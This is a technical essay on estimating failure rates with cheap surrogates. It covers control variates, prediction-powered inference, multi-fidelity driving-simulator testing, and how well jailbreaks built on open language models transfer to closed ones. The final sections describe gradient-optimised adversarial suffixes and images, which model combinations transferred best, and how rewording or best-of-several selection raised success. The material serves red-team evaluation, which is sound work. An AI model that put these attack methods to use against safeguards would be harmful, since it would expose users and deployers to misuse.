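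Gaussian processes are poorly suited to jailbreaks. The usual kind assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and O'Hagan's 2004 tutorial lists sudden jumps in the output as an open difficulty. Rewording a jailbreak can cause such a jump, so replaying one attack may reveal little about similar ones. Estimating the average success rate over many attacks is easier, because it doesn't require measuring how similar the attacks are.

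### Estimating an average from two systems

Let a red team run N attacks on the surrogate and a random n of them on the target as well. It can then estimate the target's average success rate as

(target mean on n) + a × (surrogate mean on N − surrogate mean on the same n)

The team chooses the weight a. The bracket corrects for luck in drawing the n attacks. If the surrogate's success rate is higher on those n than on all N, the sample probably contains too many strong attacks, so the formula lowers the estimate of the target's rate.

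Suppose 20% of 10,000 attacks succeed on the surrogate. The team replays a random 500 of them on the target, where 7.2% succeed. Of those 500, 23% had succeeded on the surrogate. If the coefficient *a* is 0.24, the corrected estimate is 7.2% + 0.24 × (20% − 23%), or about 6.5%.

Statisticians call the surrogate's result a control variate. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the proof that a bad surrogate does not bias the estimate. A random sample of *n* attacks has, on average, the same surrogate success rate as the full *N*. Whatever the surrogate's errors, the bracketed difference therefore averages zero over repeated samples, even after it is multiplied by *a*, so the estimate has the same average as the plain target mean, which is unbiased.

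This argument holds only if the n attacks are a random sample and a is fixed beforehand. If the team computes a from the same n attacks, both a and the bracket depend on which attacks were drawn, so their product need not average to zero. The resulting bias is usually small and shrinks as n grows. A team can avoid it by choosing a from a separate pilot sample.

The surrogate does affect the variance, the average squared error that comes from the luck of the draw. Let σ_T and σ_S be the standard deviations of individual results on the target and the surrogate, and let c be the correlation between the two results for the same attack. The bracket has variance σ_S² × (1/n − 1/N), because the n attacks belong to the N. Its covariance with the target mean is −c × σ_T × σ_S × (1/n − 1/N). Putting these together, the variance of the estimate is

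σ_T²/n + (1/n − 1/N) × (a² × σ_S² − 2a × c × σ_T × σ_S)

The best weight is the one that makes the last bracket as small as possible, which is a = c × σ_T/σ_S. Substituting it leaves

(σ_T²/n) × [1 − c² × (1 − n/N)]

The first factor is the variance without a surrogate, and the second is the fraction of that variance that remains with one. When c is 0.9, n is 100 and N is 10,000, the second factor is 1 − 0.81 × 0.99, or about 0.20. The variance therefore falls by about 80%, and 100 target runs with the surrogate are as informative as about 500 without it. When c is zero, the best a is also zero, so the estimate is just the mean of the target runs and the work on the surrogate is wasted.

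### How much a surrogate helps with attack success

No published study seems to have applied this formula to attack success rates, but the two tables of 1,000 attacks given earlier supply everything it needs. In the first, 200 attacks succeeded on the surrogate, 60 on the target and 50 on both. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.038, and the two variances are 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Hence

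c = 0.038 ÷ √(0.16 × 0.0564) ≈ 0.40

Since c² is 0.16, the variance falls by at most 16%, even with unlimited surrogate runs. In the second table, where 150 attacks succeeded on the target, c is 0.14 and the reduction is at most 2%.

The best weight in the first table is 0.038 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.24. When each result is either a success or a failure, the best weight always equals the transfer rate minus the false-pass rate, here 25% − 1.25%. A surrogate is therefore useful to the extent that attacks that succeed on it work on the target more often than attacks that fail on it. If both work equally often, the surrogate doesn't help, even if the transfer rate is high.

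A simpler estimate uses the same formula with a = 1, which shifts the surrogate's overall rate by the gap observed on the replayed attacks. It is unbiased, but in the first table its variance is up to 2.5 times that of ignoring the surrogate.

A surrogate's consistent errors do harm when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) explains that a model can be systematically too high and still correlate strongly with the accurate one. For a failure rate, however, it says the correlation that matters is between the two models' verdicts, so they must agree on *which* cases fail. Suppose all 60 attacks that succeeded on the target had also succeeded on the surrogate, giving it a miss rate of zero. The surrogate's other 140 successes would still hold c down to 0.51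 and the saving to 26%. To reach a correlation of 0.9 with a target that fails on 6% of attacks, a surrogate must fail on between about 5% and 7%.

Randomness in the responses also limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose 12% of attacks work on the target half the time and the rest never work. If a team ran each attack once on the target and once on a perfect copy of it, the correlation would be only 0.47, because the two would often disagree by chance. Running each attack many times on the copy and recording the share of successes raises the correlation to 0.68 and the possible saving from 22% to 47%. The formula doesn't require the surrogate's result to be a yes or a no, so red teams could also use a judge's numerical score for how harmful the surrogate's response was, which might separate attacks that nearly worked from those that failed completely.

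### Splitting a budget

So far surrogate runs have been free. The variance formula can also be written as

σ_T² × [(1 − c²)/n + c²/N]

The first term is uncertainty that only target runs can reduce, and the second is uncertainty that surrogate runs can reduce as well. If one surrogate run costs a fraction w of a target run, the best split of a fixed budget has

N/n = √(c² ÷ [w × (1 − c²)])

A stronger correlation or a cheaper surrogate moves money away from the target. At this split the variance, compared with spending the whole budget on the target, is

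(√(1 − c²) + c × √w)²

The surrogate is worth paying for only if this value is below 1. The table shows the results of these formulas for a budget that would pay for 1,000 target runs.

| Correlation c | Surrogate cost w | Target runs n | Surrogate runs N | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/100 | 958 | 4,182 | −9% |
| 0.4 | 1/10 | 879 | 1,213 | +9% |
| 0.7 | 1/100 | 911 | 8,927 | −39% |
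| 0.7 | 1/10 | 763 | 2,366 | −12% |
| 0.9 | 1/100 | 829 | 17,114 | −72% |
| 0.9 | 1/10 | 605 | 3,950 | −48% |

Even when the correlation is 0.9 and the surrogate costs a hundredth as much as the target, more than four-fifths of the budget still goes to runs on the target. At a correlation of 0.4, the surrogate is worth using only if it costs less than about 1/23 as much as the target. For the second table of attacks, where the correlation is 0.14, the threshold is about 1/200.

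These thresholds concern only the precision of an average. A team may have other good reasons to use a surrogate, such as keeping dangerous agents off the open internet. And if the vendor limits the number of target queries, spending money on surrogate runs doesn't reduce the number of target runs, so any positive correlation between their results helps a little.

The formulas assume that the team already knows c. *Modern Monte Carlo Methods for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (2020) warns that errors in the estimated correlation carry over into the chosen weight and split. This is a problem for attacks because successes on the target are usually scarce. A pilot of 100 random attacks from the first table would contain about one that fails on the surrogate but works on the target. A third of such pilots would contain none, which would make the surrogate look better than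 it is.

With several surrogates, the 2018 survey's formula makes each model's contribution depend on the compute requirements and correlations of all the models. A second surrogate that takes the same compute and has the same correlation as the first adds nothing, but one that takes much less compute can help even if its correlation is lower. Two fine-tuned versions of the same open model may therefore help little more than one. How best to split runs among many models is still a research topic, which *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) addresses.

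### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same formula from a different problem. They had a small set of examples with trustworthy labels, usually from people, and a huge set that a model could label cheaply but unreliably. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this situation in 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses it to evaluate language systems, in a form equivalent to

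(human mean on the labelled set) + λ × (predicted mean on the unlabelled set − predicted mean on the labelled set)

The weight λ corresponds to a, and the estimate is again unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the predictions. The only difference is that the large set here excludes the labelled examples. With the best λ, the reduction in variance is exactly the one given above, if N counts both sets together. The original method in effect set λ to 1, which can make the variance higher with a weak predictor than with none. In a later version, PPI++, λ is estimated from the data.

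According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing literature uses these methods to combine the verdicts of cheap automated judges with a smaller amount of human feedback. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) addresses the budget question for AI systems, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to multiple predictors.

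In most of this work, evaluators run the system they care about every time and use cheaper labels in place of some human grades. A red team with a surrogate target also substitutes the surrogate for the target in some runs. It needs to correct for both substitutions, because an "unbiased" estimate is unbiased only relative to the most trusted measurement in the formula. If an automated judge grades the n replays on the target, the estimate inherits all of that judge's errors. Those errors could be large, since Schwinn and colleagues found that only about 22% of flagged responses were really harmful.

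The general control-variate formula handles this by adding a second correction. Suppose a team runs 20,000 attacks on a surrogate, replays a random 2,000 on the target, and has people label the target's responses to a random 200 of those. An automated judge grades every response from both models.

| Measurement | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target, graded by people | 200 | 3% |
| Target, graded by the judge | the same 200 | 7% |
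| Target, graded by the judge | 2,000 | 6% |
| Surrogate, graded by the judge | the same 2,000 | 21% |
| Surrogate, graded by the judge | 20,000 | 20% |

With weights of 0.4 for the judge and 0.1 for the surrogate, the estimate is 3% + 0.4 × (6% − 7%) + 0.1 × (20% − 21%), or 2.5%. The surrogate's 20% and the judge's 6% are both far too high, but neither error biases the result. The drawback is that the estimate depends on 200 human labels, only six of which record a real success.

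### When failures are rare

The method is weakest when counts are that small. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works on the target and the team replays a random 100. About 90% of the time, it will see no successes. The estimate is then *a* times the bracket, so it depends only on the surrogate's results and a weight the team chose in advance.

If none of those 100 attacks had succeeded on the surrogate either, the usual calculation would give a dangerously narrow margin of error. If the surrogate's success rate on 10,000 attacks is 0.1% and the team had set *a* at 0.9, the estimate is 0.09%. Because the two systems agreed on every replayed attack, the standard formula assigns no sampling error to the replays and gives a margin of about 0.06 points. But a hundred target runs without a success show only that the rate is probably below 3%, by the 3/n rule. The extra precision comes from assuming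 that the surrogate's rare successes mostly carry over to the target, which none of the replays tested. If one of the hundred attacks had succeeded on the surrogate and failed on the target, the estimate would have been −0.8%, an impossible success rate.

When failures are rare, engineers often use importance sampling. They draw more cases from the regions where the simulation predicts failure, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A red team can do the same by replaying on the target a larger share of the attacks that succeeded on the surrogate than of those that failed, then weighting each group's results by the group's true size.

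Suppose the team replays 100 surrogate successes and 100 surrogate failures from the first table of attacks, and 25 of the successes and one of the failures work on the target. Surrogate successes make up 20% of all attacks, so the estimate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 1% = 5.8%, close to the true 6%. Without the weights, it would be 26 out of 200, or 13%. An even split is nearly optimal here and cuts the variance by about 45%, compared with at most 16% for the control variate. For the second table, the best split cuts the variance by only about 3%, because most attacks that work on the target fail on the surrogate, and the surrogate's results don't distinguish them from its other failures.

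According to Chaudhuri and Willcox, importance sampling stays unbiased if every case that could occur has some chance of being drawn, however strongly the sampling favours some regions. A poor cheap simulation then only makes the estimate less precise. A red team that replays only the attacks that succeeded on the surrogate breaks this condition. If it counts the other attacks as harmless, it will estimate 5% for both tables, which is nearly right for the first but only a third of the true value for the second.

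Sampling a few of the attacks that failed on the surrogate removes the bias, but rare misses are still hard to count. If 100,000 attacks fail on the surrogate and the team replays 100 of them on the target, each replay represents 1,000 attacks. The estimated number of working attacks among the 100,000 is therefore zero if no replay succeeds, and rises by 1,000 with each success.

### Selected attacks and adaptive attackers

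When a red team refines each attack until it works on the surrogate and replays only the refined attacks on the target, all n attacks have already succeeded on the surrogate, so the bracketed term no longer averages zero.

This team can't use the formula to correct its estimate, because the weight depends on the false-pass rate, which the team has not measured. In both tables, 25% of surrogate successes work on the target, and 20% of all attacks succeed on the surrogate. With the first table's weight of 0.2375, the formula gives 25% + 0.2375 × (20% − 100%) = 6%, and with the second table's weight of 0.125 it gives 15%. Each answer is correct for its own table.

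Refinement also changes the attacks. An optimizer that tries thousands of variations on one model may exploit quirks of that model, so refined attacks can transfer at a different rate from attacks that succeeded on the first try. To correct for this, a team has to define its population as everything the refining procedure produces, including abandoned attempts, and replay a random sample from that population on the deployed target.

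Most prediction-powered methods assume that evaluators choose which cases to label independently of earlier results, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* develops valid estimates for comparisons chosen based on previous answers. Such methods help a red team that decides what to replay next according to what has worked so far. They rely on the evaluator controlling which cases are selected, which isn't possible when hostile users choose the attacks.

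The average success rate can also understate how often an attacker will succeed. Suppose there are ten equally large families of attack, nine of which succeed 1% of the time and the tenth 51% of the time. The average is 6%, and a well-designed mixture of surrogate and target runs could estimate it precisely. But an attacker who tries each family a few times will soon settle on the tenth and succeed about half the time. A red team can estimate each family's rate separately, but it must then divide its target runs into ten smaller samples. It also needs to know the correlation between surrogate and target results within each family, because a surrogate that tracks the target well on the other nine may fail on the tenth.

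## Driving and flight simulators: finding failures cheaply and confirming them expensively

Developers of self-driving cars and aircraft controllers look for the rare conditions that make their systems fail, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at the wrong moment. Random tests seldom produce these conditions. A detailed simulator, which models the sensors and the physics and runs the full control software, is usually too slow for a long search, so engineers often search in a crude simulator and check what they find in the detailed one. They want to find particular failures rather than estimate an average failure rate.

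*SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, distinguishes two ways a crude simulator and a detailed one can disagree. Some failures occur only in the crude simulator. These are spurious, and following them up wastes effort. Failures that occur only in the detailed simulator are more serious, because a search in the crude one misses them. Checking every failure found in the crude simulator against the detailed one filters out the spurious failures but doesn't find the missed ones.

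### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a program, called the adversary, to make the system under test fail by controlling the system's surroundings. In a driving test, for example, the adversary might set a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors at each time step. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the method's earlier uses.

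The adversary learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. At each step before a failure, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the adversary's action under a model of normal conditions. A run that ends without a failure gets an infinite penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total reward goes to the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. For example, three mildly unusual steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a combined probability of 0.025. Two ordinary steps and a very rare one, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, have a combined probability of about 0.0008 and earn a much lower reward.

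This training can take thousands of simulations. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, moved most of it to a crude simulator. They adapted the backward algorithm, which trains a program from a single demonstration by starting near the demonstration's end. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversary in the crude simulator until it causes a collision.
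2. Replay its actions in the detailed simulator to get a matching sequence of situations. The replay itself need not end in a collision.
3. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that sequence, and train the adversary to cause a collision from there.
4. Each time it succeeds, move the starting point four steps earlier and train again, until the start of the sequence.
5. If the adversary reaches a training limit without a collision, move the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the failure as spurious.

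Near the end of the sequence, the adversary needs only a few actions to cause a collision. By the time the starting point moves back, the adversary has already learned most of what comes later. Many spurious failures also take little computation to reject, because the first runs are short. Random variation during training lets the adversary depart from the demonstration, so it can find a collision that resembles the crude simulator's without matching it exactly.

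### Savings in the detailed simulator

In the case studies, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian starts to cross. Koren and colleagues counted the simulation steps needed to find a collision, with and without help from a crude simulator.

| What the crude simulator lacked | Crude steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
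| Short time steps (0.5 seconds instead of 0.1) | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) |
| Precision (values rounded to one decimal place) | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) |
| A filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) |
| A realistic perception system using lidar (laser ranging) | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) |

In the first three studies, the researchers also tried reusing the adversary's network from the crude simulator instead of training a new one. This further reduced the number of steps in the detailed simulator, to between 6% and 34% of the number used by the direct search.

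The method saves time only if crude steps are fast. In the filter study, 112,000 crude steps saved 26,200 detailed ones, so a crude step had to take less than about 23% as long as a detailed step. In practice, the difference in speed can be far larger. On DriveSim, Nvidia's commercial simulator with realistic graphics, the method found a failure in 4,060 detailed steps and ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

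These results are encouraging, but Koren and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs. The car's controller was a simple formula for following other vehicles, even in DriveSim. In the first four studies, the crude simulator was also just the detailed one with a feature removed or simplified, whereas an independently built surrogate may differ from its target in many ways at once.

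Step 5 can also reject a real failure if the confirming search is weak. In several cases, an adversary trained from scratch found a collision in the detailed simulator when one that kept its old network did not. The researchers suspect that the old network had settled into too narrow a range of actions.

### Letting the search choose the simulator

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation can switch simulators after every test. It gives each test a robustness value, the margin by which the system met its safety requirement. A negative value means the system broke the requirement, and the test is then called a counterexample. For example, if a car must stay at least 5 metres from the next one but gets as close as 3 metres, the value is −2.

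The method links the simulators with Kennedy and O'Hagan's scale factor and discrepancy. It then chooses the test and the simulator with the highest value of

(expected information about the worst violation) ÷ (cost of the run)

Suppose a detailed run takes 5 units of compute and should yield 3 units of information, or 0.6 per unit of compute. A crude run that takes 1 unit of compute and should yield 1 unit of information is the better choice. Where the simulators probably differ, the crude run might yield only 0.3 units of information, and the method would choose the detailed run.

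Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, tried this on three toy problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. They assumed that a detailed run uses five times the resources of a crude one. The method needed 10% to 24% fewer detailed runs than a search using only the detailed simulator, but in the landing task the detailed-only search found more severe violations. Its lowest robustness value averaged −0.55, compared with −0.36 and −0.49 for the two searches that mixed crude and detailed runs.

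The follow-up, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), covered five tasks, three of them in simulated traffic, and used two or three simulators. With two simulators, 8% to 27% of the runs were in the detailed one. Each real counterexample took 2.7% to 70% less computation to find than with ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the detailed simulator alone, depending on the task and the number of simulators. A larger share of the counterexamples was also real than in searches that used only a less detailed simulator, with an improvement of about 26% for the pole, 30% for the spacecraft and 12% for highway driving.

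The mixed search used less compute per failure, but in four of the five tasks the detailed-only search found more real counterexamples in the same 200 tests. Some of the differences in "fidelity" were changes to the task itself. The detailed version of the pole problem pushed the cart twice as hard, and the detailed highway had 25 cars instead of 23.

Beard and Baheri pass information in both directions between a crude simulator and a more detailed one. Their adversary starts in the crude simulator and counts the actions it has tried in each situation. After enough steps in familiar situations, it moves to the detailed simulator. If it then meets a run of situations that are unfamiliar in both simulators, it returns to the crude one to explore them with less computation. Data from the detailed simulator replaces the crude simulator's data wherever there is enough of it, which makes later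 searches in the crude simulator more accurate. A final check discards any failure that could not happen in the most detailed simulator.

Beard and Baheri tested this on a four-by-four grid where the adversary tries to intercept another agent. Only the detailed version includes puddles, which slow both agents down. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed version alone. The advantage disappeared as the searches converged. The grid is tiny, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle continuous quantities such as speed.

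### The same tests in two simulators

All of these methods depend on the crude simulator's failures also occurring in the detailed one. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, measured how often failures found in one commercial driving simulator recurred in another, using PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. An automated search in each simulator produced 400 tests in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian. The researchers called a test unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian, and then reran it in the other simulator.

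| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tests that were unsafe again (transfer rate) | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Safe tests that became unsafe (false-pass rate) | 38 of 171 (22%) | 0 of 164 (0%) |
| Tests with the same verdict | 211 of 400 (53%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The two simulators agreed on 53% of the tests supplied by one of them and 94% of those supplied by the other. An agreement rate therefore depends on how the tests were chosen as well as on which systems are compared.

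Suppose Pro-SiVIC were the surrogate and PreScan the target. A team that searched in Pro-SiVIC and confirmed its findings in PreScan would see only the right-hand column. Nine in ten failures would also occur in PreScan, and no test that was safe in Pro-SiVIC would be unsafe there. But the search that started in PreScan found 229 failures, and 151 of them (66%) did not occur in Pro-SiVIC. Replaying a random sample of the surrogate's safe tests normally exposes missed failures, but it would have found none here because those tests all came from the Pro-SiVIC search, which had not reached the conditions where the simulators differ.

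Of the 151 failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. In both simulators, every test with the car at 72 kilometres per hour or more was unsafe, so a general weakness may transfer even when many individual tests do not.

Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible, so more complex scenes could well produce larger differences. Comparing the simulators also can't show which one was right, because neither is the real world.

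### Simulation and a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulator with a one-sixteenth-scale physical car on an 11-metre track. They distorted the camera images, for example with blur or fog, and ran 285 combinations of distortion, strength and driving network in both settings. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%.

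The physical car failed 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, a false-pass rate of 29%. Part of this gap may come from the driving networks, because the researchers trained one copy of each on simulated images and another on real ones. In ordinary driving, the two copies' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed that difference.

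Deliberate attacks on the driving networks reversed the pattern. The team added a computed disturbance to every image to push the steering left or right. Of 36 pairs of runs, 20 matched, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse on the physical car, perhaps because noise in real images weakens the attack. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. But there is little evidence that a pass in simulation can be trusted, because the simulated car passed only four of the 36 runs. The physical car passed those four too, but with so few passes, the share of simulated passes that would fail on the physical car could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

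Uncertainty measured in the simulator helped identify which passes to distrust. The team estimated each network's uncertainty by randomly turning off parts of it and measuring how much its steering varied. Of the 42 passed tests with above-median uncertainty, the physical car failed 21. It failed only four of the other 44. Running only the high-uncertainty tests, about half of the total, on the physical car would have caught 84% of the failures that the simulator missed. This result needs checking on new data, since the team also tried other measures and found them unhelpful.

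Testers can also replace the simulation one part at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation, two setups that combine a physical vehicle with simulation, and fully real driving. It separates differences in how the vehicle moves, what it perceives and how it behaves. The software itself can also introduce error. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which covers testing at several companies, reports one participant's observation that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit a vehicle's hardware. Developers who tested the network before this step would have tested a different version from the one in the vehicle.

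### Counting only failures that simulators share

Some researchers use several crude simulators and trust only the failures that all of them show. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call a pair of such simulators "digital siblings". They grouped test roads by shape and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. If a car fails on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the group's combined score is 40%. If the car never fails on those roads in one simulator, the score is zero.

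They compared these scores with failure rates in a third simulator, a close model of the same kind of miniature car. The combined score predicted failures better than either sibling alone in four of six cases, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.71. These figures don't measure agreement with a physical car. The third simulator's steering commands matched the physical car's, but in the earlier study, matching steering had not guaranteed matching paths.

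*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies a stricter rule with three simulators. It labels failures valid if they occur in all three and invalid if they occur in only some. This is a sensible way to decide which failures to investigate first, but "invalid" is too strong. If only one simulator models reflections properly, a real failure caused by reflections will occur only in that simulator.

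Requiring two simulators to agree removes false alarms but can only increase the number of missed failures. When Borg and colleagues reran PreScan's 400 tests, 78 were unsafe in both simulators and 267 in at least one. Engineers who can run only a few physical tests may reasonably start with the 78. To argue that the system is safe, they would also have to explain the other 189.

### Starting some searches in the detailed system

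Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in a detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the crude one, and that steering the search towards a failure found in the crude simulator can make them harder to find. They consider this a minor concern when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure.

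Suppose a detailed simulator contains 30 distinct failures, of which 20 have a close counterpart in the crude one. Even a perfect crude search, followed by perfect confirmation, will find only about 20. Finding the other ten requires searches that start in the detailed simulator, which take a lot of computing time. If one random detailed test in 1,000 reveals such a failure, then by the 3/n rule it takes about 3,000 tests to be reasonably sure of seeing one. A red team can less easily skip these searches, because an attacker who can use the deployed target will search there from the start.

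*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) reduces computing time by learning from a detailed driving simulator and a faster version of it at once. It runs each training test in both, and the faster version has 16 adjustable settings, such as shadows and the number of updates per second. The method favours settings that give the same pass-or-fail result as the detailed version in much less time. It also favours test conditions that cause a failure in the detailed version, so the search moves towards similar conditions even when the faster version misses the failure.

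After 500 training tests, the best simplified version ran in a quarter of the time. The car then failed in both versions in 74% of the tests the method chose, compared with 17% of random tests in the detailed version. The method therefore found more than four times as many failures per test and ran each test four times as fast, so the two gains contributed about equally to a total speedup of almost 18 times. With looser or tighter limits on running time, the speedup was only eight or nine times. Even during training, when every test ran twice, the method overtook random testing in the detailed version within 50 to 80 minutes.

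## Jailbreaks developed on open models and tried on closed ones

Red teams often develop jailbreaks on an open-weight model and then try them on a closed commercial one. In 2023 this worked surprisingly well. Later studies found much less transfer, and researchers can now partly explain when to expect it.

### The 2023 results

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that adds a suffix of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request. It repeatedly revises the suffix to make an open model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Each revision uses the model's gradients, so the program can't run on a closed model.

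The researchers made two suffixes using the open model Vicuna in two sizes, and a third using Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They used 25 harmful requests to make the suffixes and 388 others to test them on five commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
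| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different totals, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. The same four suffixes worked on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on about eight of the 388 requests to Claude 2. Those eight are still a real finding, because Claude 2 refused every request without a suffix.

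The columns are not quite comparable. The GPT and Claude models gave one reply per suffix, at a setting meant to remove randomness. PaLM 2 gave eight, and the attack counted as successful if any of them was harmful. In the bottom row, an attack therefore had up to 32 chances to succeed against PaLM 2 and four against GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, which made Vicuna a rough copy of the target. They also found signs of overfitting. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, while the suffix's score on the open models levelled off. Lin, Han and colleagues later gave a similar explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. In their analysis, the optimised text draws the source model's attention away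 from the harmful words in a request, but the target still attends to those words and refuses.

A suffix made with the smaller Vicuna alone worked on 98% of new requests to that model. If the transferred suffixes did about as well on Vicuna, the success rates on commercial models are close to transfer rates. But we can learn almost nothing about the false-pass rate from this experiment, because hardly any attacks failed on the surrogate.

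One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on the target, GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

### Attempts to reproduce broad transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the same optimisation method on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each of the source-model combinations that had worked best in 2023, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful responses compared with plain requests. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and on one version of Starling.

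The models that resisted had all been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Optimising suffixes directly on these models didn't help much. On the larger Llama 2 chat model, it raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 4 percentage points, or about three responses out of 75. Suffixes did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction, although the two belong to the same family.

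Meade and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the 2023 results, some of which they reproduced. Several things differed.

One factor was the choice of targets. Transfer between ChatGPT and a model trained on its answers, in either direction, is an easier test than transfer to Llama 2.

Reported success rates also depend on how suffixes are selected. The 2023 figures are for the best of several suffixes or count a success if any of them works, whereas the 2024 figures are averages over three. Suppose three suffixes work on 45%, 5% and 1% of requests. The best rate is 45%, but the average is 17%. An attacker can keep the best suffix, so 45% may be the right number for estimating risk, but another team that runs the program once should not expect to see it. Results can vary widely between runs. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three runs of a version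 of the method on Llama 3 8B, with an average success rate on that model of 31.5% and a standard deviation of 27.6 points.

The studies also judged responses differently. Meade and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard, a classifier that labels responses as harmful or harmless, because they considered the older check for refusal phrases too brittle. With the phrase check, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

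That last result is hard to interpret because OpenAI might have patched GPT-4 against these suffixes by 2024. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their findings before publishing, and expected their published examples to stop working. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which filters or system prompts were in place, so Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions about closed models. A transfer rate for a commercial system describes that system on the date it was tested, and a later failure to reproduce the rate doesn't show that the first measurement was wrong.

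### Images that jailbreak only one model

The results for images were starker. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. They optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests. This always worked on the attacked model, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had safety training. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same language model or the same vision component.

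Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but on no other model. A red team would probably have wrongly expected an image that defeated eight different surrogates to defeat a ninth.

The researchers then looked for easier cases, using models that started from identical parameters and differed in one detail of their training.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Effect of the image on the target |
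|---|---|
| Extra training data | Harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | About 40%, against 30% without the attack |
| Two training stages instead of one | No transfer |

The score on the attacked models was about 87.5%. In the middle row, more training on the same data was enough to remove most of the effect, so anyone who tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may not be able to rely on the test results.

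Attacking more of the target's close relatives did help. Images developed against eight of them worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, except when the target was the model with two training stages. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

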